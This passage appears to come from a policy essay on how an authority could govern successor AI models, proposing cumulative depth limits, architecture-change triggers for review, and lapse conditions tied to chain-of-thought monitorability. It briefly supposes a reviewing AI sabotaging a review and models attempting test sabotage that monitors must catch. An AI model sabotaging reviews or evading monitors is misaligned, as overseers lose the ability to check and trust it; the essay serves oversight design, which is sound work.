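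An authority can prevent most of this drift by comparing each successor with the last model that had a full assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the total increase in depth were limited to 25%, a third increase of 10% would trigger a new full assessment, because the total would reach 33%. This works for measurable quantities. A limit on total change is harder to set for interpretability, where a probe might become slightly less reliable with every generation, unless the authority keeps the old test questions and runs them on every model.

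### Letting form trigger the review

The earlier tests can help here, even though they are poor at deciding what to permit. Inspectors can check a model's parts quickly, while judging its evidence is slow. A combined rule could use the quick check to decide which successors need a thorough review:

> The authority must review any successor that changes how information moves between tokens or layers, or how much the model can compute without writing readable text. The successor may be trained and used only if the evidence accepted for its predecessor still applies or has been replaced.

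The authority would publish a list of changes that trigger a review. It might include a new kind of token mixer, a change in which earlier tokens a layer can read, any new path from a late layer back to an early one, and the 25% limit on added depth. Replacing layer normalization with the root-mean-square version would not trigger a review. An overly broad trigger would only cause an unnecessary review, whereas an overly broad definition in the original rule would ban a harmless design. Designers would gain nothing from adding softmax layers with one-token windows, because a high softmax share would no longer be grounds for approval.

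The review would need two stages. Before training, inspectors can read the code, calculate the depth and ask how the developer will replace any evidence the new design destroys. They can run behavioural tests and probes only once the model exists. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base their training limits on a model's capabilities, but concluded that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Inspectors can therefore reject a design with an unmonitorable loop at the first stage, but they can't yet tell whether an ordinary-looking design will behave well.

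AI tools could do much of the code reading. Scher proposes automated reviews that report only whether the code breaks the rules, so inspectors don't have to see a company's secrets. But he warns that the reviewing AI must resist manipulation and must not try to sabotage the review. The authority should therefore not use the system that designed the successor, or a closely related one, as the only reviewer.

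The Code also offers a useful way to decide when an approval should lapse. Providers must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. For the example model, the list could include a depth above 7,000 or a drop in the share of test sabotage attempts that the monitor catches. Everyone would then know, before the next design appeared, which results the approval depended on.

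A rule triggered by changes in architecture would still miss changes in training. A developer could keep every layer of a transformer but train it in a way that made its chain of thought less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, attributed worsening monitorability to causes other than architecture. The authority would therefore need to repeat the behavioural tests and the monitor check for every successor, even if its architecture had not changed.
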